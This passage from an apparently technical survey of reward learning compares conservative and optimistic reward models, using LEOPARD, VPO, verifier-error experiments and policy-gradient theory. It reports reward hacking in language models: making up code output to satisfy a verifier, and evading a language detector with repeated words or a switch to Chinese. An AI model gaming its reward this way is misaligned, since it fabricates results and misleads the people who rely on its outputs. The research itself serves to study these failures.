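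The effect of a fixed k already shrinks as data accumulate, because u shrinks. In VPO, the effect of a fixed weight α depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over comparisons. With a sum, the effect shrinks faster than the standard error, so α has to grow with the square root of the number of comparisons to match it. With an average, the effect never shrinks, so α has to be divided by that square root instead. Cen and colleagues used a schedule close to this online, which reduces a weight of 0.1 to about 0.0014 over 5,000 steps. Copying a weight between implementations without checking which loss each uses could greatly change the degree of optimism.

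The value of k also means little unless u is the right size. If an ensemble reports half the true uncertainty for all three behaviours, the good behaviour wins for k between −1.6 and −0.8, so k = −1 now works well. Rescaling k easily corrects a uniform error like this. An error only in the uncertainty for junk is much worse. If the ensemble rates junk at 9 ± 2 instead of 9 ± 8, junk wins for every k from about −2.7 to 2, and below that the agent picks the mediocre behaviour, so no conservative setting leads to the good one.

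A developer can check u by having people compare the trained agent's behaviour with the reference. The win rate gives a measured lead. If that lead often falls outside r̂ ± u, then u is too small. Old comparisons are a poor test because they may contain none of the behaviour that training has selected.

Overoptimisation suggests too much optimism, as does an agent that keeps returning to behaviour people have already rejected. If fitted leads grow without limit, the bonus is outweighing the comparisons. Large swings between rounds are more ambiguous, since the larger weight in the PaLM 2 experiment caused bigger swings but also gave the better final model. Even a well-repaired reward can fail under more training than it was built for, as PBRR's did in insulin dosing when the researchers trained new policies for much longer.

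If the agent is too cautious, its policy stays close to the reference and new batches of comparisons contain little new behaviour. The clearest sign of this is that people prefer the agent's behaviour when the developer raises k. In the three-behaviour example, the good behaviour's true reward is 3 points higher than the mediocre one's, so people would prefer it about 95% of the time. Ten comparisons between agents trained at k = −1 and k = −0.6 would almost certainly reveal the difference.

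This test works only if the behaviour is safe to try and someone can judge it. Cen and colleagues leave automatic rules for choosing α to future work. If the dataset is fixed and the result can't be tested, the estimates alone can't show whether −0.6 or −1 is better, so the developer has to decide how much estimated return to give up for a better worst case.

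## Whether conservative rewards prevent stagnation at mediocre behaviour

Suppose an agent's current behaviour is worth 5 points, the best behaviour it could learn is worth 8, and a behaviour between the two is worth 6. Training changes behaviour gradually, so the agent has to pass through the middle behaviour to reach the best one. An error in the reward model can stop it in three ways:

| Error in the reward model | Rating of current behaviour | Rating of middle behaviour | Rating of best behaviour | Where training stops |
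|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current behaviour too high | 9 | 6 | 8 | Current |
| Best behaviour too low | 5 | 6 | 4 | Middle |
| Middle behaviour too low | 5 | 3 | 8 | Current |

A conservative reward model lowers the rewards that the feedback leaves uncertain. If the 9 is a guess about behaviour that nobody has judged, subtracting 4 ends the stagnation. But people who keep giving feedback mostly judge what the agent currently does, so the reward for that behaviour is usually the least uncertain of the three. The model then lowers the rewards for the other two behaviours. Starting from correct ratings, subtracting 4 from the best behaviour or 3 from the middle one produces the errors in the lower rows.

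Both errors appeared in earlier examples. Full caution ruled out the good behaviour in the three-behaviour example, and reversing UBP2's bonus may have ruled out gripping the drawer handle, which is a necessary step.

### Ranking demonstrations above the agent

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, a method that pushes down the reward for whatever the agent does. It learns from comparisons and from positive and negative demonstrations (examples of good and bad behaviour). It assumes that every positive demonstration is better than everything the agent has done, and that every negative one is worse. Training runs in rounds, and each round adds the agent's new trajectories to the ranking, so the assumption covers future behaviour too. If someone has ranked the demonstrations against one another, LEOPARD also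 uses that ranking.

The probability model extends Bradley–Terry from two options to many. For each trajectory τ that ranks above others, it gives the probability that a person would pick τ from a set containing τ and everything below it:

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / [exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))]

The sum runs over the trajectories τ′ ranked below τ, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The loss adds up −log P(τ) over all the rankings, with each comparison counting as a ranking of two. It also penalizes abrupt changes in reward between consecutive steps.

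For example, suppose β is 1, a demonstration has a return of 3 and three agent trajectories have returns of 0, so the demonstration's probability is 87%. If the reward model gives one of the agent's trajectories a return of 3, the probability falls to 48%. Gradient descent then lowers that trajectory's return at a rate of 0.48 and each of the other two at a rate of 0.02. Training therefore lowers the return of the agent behaviour the model rates highest the fastest, much as in Conservative Q-learning and PET.

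Brown and colleagues don't describe LEOPARD as conservative, but it has a conservative effect. It lowers the rating of the agent's current behaviour relative to a trusted reference, which can correct an inflated rating. However, the size of the reduction depends on the rating and not on how uncertain that rating is, so LEOPARD also lowers the rating of behaviour that has been thoroughly judged.

### When the next step looks worse

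In an example from the same paper, an agent can behave in three ways, A, B and C. The person prefers C to B and B to A, and demonstrates both B and C. The agent starts at A and can reach C only by way of B. Brown and colleagues use this example to reject a simpler loss that pools the demonstrations:

P(pool) = Σ_demos exp(R) / [Σ_demos exp(R) + Σ_agent exp(R)]

Because the formula adds the demonstrations together, one very high rating is enough to make the probability high. The table compares two possible reward models, with a separate Bradley–Terry term added to the pooled loss so that C ranks above B:

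| Reward model | A | B | C | Pooled loss | LEOPARD's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.02 | 2.15 |
| Correct order | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The pooled loss is lower for the wrong reward model. Under that model, an agent that tries B loses 2 points and returns to A, although C has the highest rating by far. LEOPARD's loss has a separate term for B that is large whenever A is rated above B. The authors admit the story is a little contrived, but it clearly shows that an agent can stagnate even when the learned reward correctly identifies the best behaviour.

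They prove a general guarantee. If LEOPARD's loss is at most ε, then for any two trajectories that a ranking puts in order:

R(better) − R(worse) > −(1/β) log(e^ε − 1)

In the proof, no term in the loss is negative, so if the total is at most ε, the term for the better trajectory is too. That term is at least log(1 + exp(−β × gap)), and solving for the gap gives the bound. With β = 1, a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, guarantees that every gap is above 0, so the reward model reproduces every ranking. A loss of 0.1 guarantees gaps above 2.25. The correct model in the table has a loss just under 0.1, and its smallest gap is 3.

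The guarantee is hard to use with realistic feedback, because ε limits the total loss over all comparisons, not the average. If people prefer one clip to another in 73 of 100 comparisons, even the best fit has a total loss of 58. The bound then allows a gap of 58 points in the wrong direction.

It also covers only the trajectories in the rankings. If the person had demonstrated C but not B, the algorithm would rank A below C and leave B unranked. Once the agent tried B, the algorithm would rank it below C as well, but would not rank it above A unless someone compared the two. LEOPARD prevents the error in the example because someone demonstrated the intermediate step.

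Another flaw of the pooled loss is that its gradient raises each demonstration in proportion to exp(R), so a demonstration that already has a high rating gets a stronger push. If two demonstrations start at 1 and 0 by chance, the first gets 73% of the upward push and the second 27%, which widens the gap. The reward model can then keep this random initial order even if the second demonstration is better. When nobody has ranked the two, LEOPARD raises the lower-rated one faster. With one agent trajectory at 0, it raises the demonstration at 0 at a rate of 0.5 and the one at 1 at a rate of 0.27.

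### What LEOPARD's results reveal about stagnation

Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments, with 16 random seeds for each setting. Half Cheetah and Ant involve robots learning to run, Lunar Lander involves landing a spacecraft, and Cliff Walking is a gridworld with a goal beyond a cliff. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, and agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations. The table gives the final true return.

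| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline: comparisons and positive demonstrations | 1540 | 1 | −684 | 150 |
| LEOPARD: comparisons and positive demonstrations | 5650 | 670 | −140 | 2630 |
| LEOPARD: comparisons only | 4960 | −252 | −163 | 1510 |
| LEOPARD: positive demonstrations only | 5020 | 580 | −34 | 3000 |
| LEOPARD: positive and negative demonstrations | 2870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
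| LEOPARD: all three | 3640 | 514 | −120 | 1580 |

One baseline was an adversarial imitation method that also uses comparisons. The other was the common practice of inferring a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons. LEOPARD beat both by a wide margin when it had comparisons and positive demonstrations. With positive demonstrations alone, the older method of inferring a reward from demonstrations outperformed LEOPARD on Cliff Walking, 849 to 580.

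LEOPARD's agents appear to have stagnated in Cliff Walking when trained on comparisons alone. An episode lasts 250 steps, and the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, where it earns 5 points per step. An agent that avoids the cliff but never finds the goal scores −250. LEOPARD averaged −252 with a standard error of 2, so its agents had evidently learned to avoid the cliff without finding the goal. With positive demonstrations, they got past this behaviour. But the demonstrations also showed them where the goal was, which may have mattered more than the lower reward for their own behaviour.

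Adding negative demonstrations roughly halved the score on Half Cheetah and cut it by three-quarters on Ant, but raised it on Cliff Walking. The researchers divided a fixed feedback budget between the types of feedback, so an agent given both kinds of demonstration had fewer positive ones to learn from. The lower scores therefore don't show that negative demonstrations are harmful in themselves.

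The gain on Cliff Walking is also uncertain, at about 1.4 standard errors. The researchers removed runs with extremely low scores in this environment, which excluded three of the 16 runs with only positive demonstrations and none of the runs with both positive and negative ones. They also changed the ranking, placing negative demonstrations below positive ones but not below the agent's behaviour, because an agent early in training can behave just as badly.

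None of these experiments varies conservatism alone. LEOPARD differs from the baselines in its loss, its use of rankings and its rule for when to stop fitting the reward. Its variants differ in the information they receive. A direct test would keep the same comparisons and demonstrations and vary only the weight of the terms that rank demonstrations above the agent's behaviour.

### When the agent overtakes its demonstrations

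LEOPARD's main assumption, that demonstrations are better than the agent's own behaviour, becomes false if the agent outperforms them. Suppose faster is better, the demonstrator runs at 8 metres per second, and the agent reaches 10. A reward model that rewards speed will score the agent's run above the demonstration. This contradicts LEOPARD's ranking and increases the loss. One way to reduce the loss is to make the reward peak near 8 metres per second, which would lead the agent to slow down.

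The outcome depends on what else distinguishes the two runs. If the demonstrator has a distinctive gait, for instance, the reward model can give that gait a bonus and still reward the agent for running faster in its usual style. Comparisons help because they can show that people prefer the agent's faster runs to its slower ones. But in LEOPARD, people compare the agent's runs only with each other, never with a demonstration, so the comparisons can't directly correct the false assumption.

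The experiments were unlikely to expose this problem, because the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward. Human demonstrations of a difficult task might be much easier to beat. A developer could periodically have people compare the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations, and drop any demonstration they no longer prefer to the agent's behaviour.

### Overrated behaviour that survives retraining

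*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that settled on bad behaviour because the reward model overrated it. The researchers fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons per task, generated by a program from the true reward, and then used the models to train simulated robot arms. Accuracy here means the share of new comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly.

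| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have favoured keeping the spoon close to the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The learned reward averaged 277 for this robot's behaviour and 124 for the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so the first robot had no incentive to change.

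More feedback should correct such an error. Tien and colleagues tested this by repeatedly sampling ten trajectories from the latest policy, comparing them with one another and with the earlier trajectories, and retraining both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the test error was still very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Perhaps ten trajectories per round added too little to the existing data, or the retraining was too brief. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the optimistic approach.

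Penalising unfamiliar behaviour didn't help either, at least in the form they tried. They trained a network to distinguish the behaviour in the reward model's data from the trained agent's behaviour, and used its output as a penalty, which made performance worse. The network stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the agent could exploit the network's errors as well as the reward model's. This was not a pessimistic reward model, but any penalty based on a learned measure of unfamiliarity could fail in the same way.

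In the scratching task, the reward model had all the measurements it needed to recognise a scratch but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved dramatically when the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Newer experiments more directly vary whether the reward errs high or low. Most train language models on problems with known answers. A program called a verifier gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. As in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, it can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Since the researchers know the correct answers, they can track true performance throughout training.

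In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of the direction of reward error. They trained a small language model on arithmetic, kept the total reward error constant and varied how much of it came from overestimating or underestimating rewards. The model ended up more accurate when more of the error came from underestimates.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them correct, and the verifier makes ten mistakes. If it accepts ten wrong answers, a third of the rewarded answers are wrong, but if it rejects ten right answers, every rewarded answer is right. Later, when 90 answers are correct, accepting ten wrong answers means that every answer gets a reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. If the verifier instead rejects ten right answers, 80 right answers get a reward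 and no wrong ones do.

Tan and colleagues created these errors mostly by flipping rewards at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used a verifier with consistent errors that a model could learn to exploit or avoid. They trained two language models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

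| Verifier's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

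The training algorithm rewards an answer only if it scores better than the model's other answers to the same problem. When the verifier accepted near misses, it soon accepted almost every answer, so the answers' scores rarely differed. The word "python" did more damage because the models began writing code they couldn't run and making up the output.

These results support erring towards low reward estimates, but only where the agent has another way to earn the reward. When the verifier rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejected every answer in some domain, training on that domain could at best plateau. An agent is in the same situation if its reward model underrates every form of the best behaviour.

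The number of errors was also a poor predictor of the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer halved the range of accepted errors but made the outcome worse, especially for one of the models. When training had reached a plateau, using the correct verifier once every ten steps mostly restored progress, but preventing the collapse with "python" took correct rewards every second step.

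*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) has a theorem about a simpler setting, in which a program samples N answers and picks one that the reward model accepts. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the chance of picking a right answer as N grows, if the model makes only false positives:

p / [p + (1 − p)α]

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and α is the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. If p is 20% and α is 10%, the limit is 71%, however many answers the program samples. With only false negatives, the limit is 100%. If p is still 20% and the model rejects half the right answers, it will accept at least one right answer in 81% of cases with 16 samples and 99.9% with 64. *TinyV* (2025) similarly proves, under some assumptions about how training progresses, that false negatives slow learning.

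The best-of-N theorem assumes that the program keeps sampling from the same distribution and accepts some right answers. Training an agent changes the distribution, because a low reward makes the agent produce that behaviour less often. And if the reward model always rejects a rare kind of excellent answer, drawing more samples won't get an answer of that kind accepted.

### When low rewards free the agent

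An agent can also stagnate when the reward is exactly right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplest setting, where outputs share no features, training changes the policy's score for an output y at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]

where π(y) is the output's current probability. A common output with a fairly good reward can therefore gain faster than a rare one with the best reward.

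Suppose the best output has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre output has reward 0.8 and probability 20%, and another 79 outputs each have reward −1 and probability 1%. The average reward is −0.62, so the best output's score rises at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284. The mediocre output gains so quickly that the best one's probability falls at first. Once the mediocre output dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best output's score rises very slowly because its small advantage over the average is multiplied by a tiny probability.

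If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1, only the best output is above average, and training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best output is rare enough. In simulations with the same three reward values, agents with the correct reward stalled at the mediocre output, while agents with the wrong reward went straight to the best one.

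This is the strongest evidence that a low reward can prevent stagnation, and the simulations change only the reward for the mediocre output. But a pessimistic reward model would usually make a different error. People would have seen the mediocre output often and the best one rarely, so the model would deduct more from the best output's reward. If the difference between the two deductions were more than 0.2, the mediocre output would have the highest rating and the agent would have no incentive to switch from it.

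A low reward for familiar behaviour helps prevent stagnation. Subtracting a constant from every reward can have a similar effect on a value-based agent. Sun and colleagues found that the subtraction helped Q-learning more than a bonus for rarely visited states did in a maze with a single reward at the far corner. The agent receives such a bonus only after visiting a new state, whereas the subtraction encourages the first visit. The ordinary preference loss can instead raise the reward for familiar behaviour, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in the tomato gridworld.

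Lowering the reward for mediocre behaviour can slow learning if that behaviour is a step towards something better, because training on one output also changes the scores of similar ones. In the example, suppose the mediocre and best outputs have a similarity of 0.5, so that half of any change to one carries over to the other. With the correct reward, the best output's score now rises at 0.158 instead of 0.016, but with a reward of −1 for the mediocre output, it rises at only 0.018. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs need not obstruct training when they resemble the best one, but can block it permanently when their features point in the opposite direction to the best output's.

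Their theory is only a modest guide to real reward models. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another model to simulate the true reward. A measure of accuracy that ignored mistakes about outputs with below-average rewards usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

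They also tested whether to reward partly correct work. Each prompt contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only if it met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward allowed it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

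The pattern did not hold in some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other. In these, the model quickly learned to meet both constraints with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward gives the model no signal until it meets both constraints, so withholding credit for partial success makes sense only if the model already meets both occasionally.
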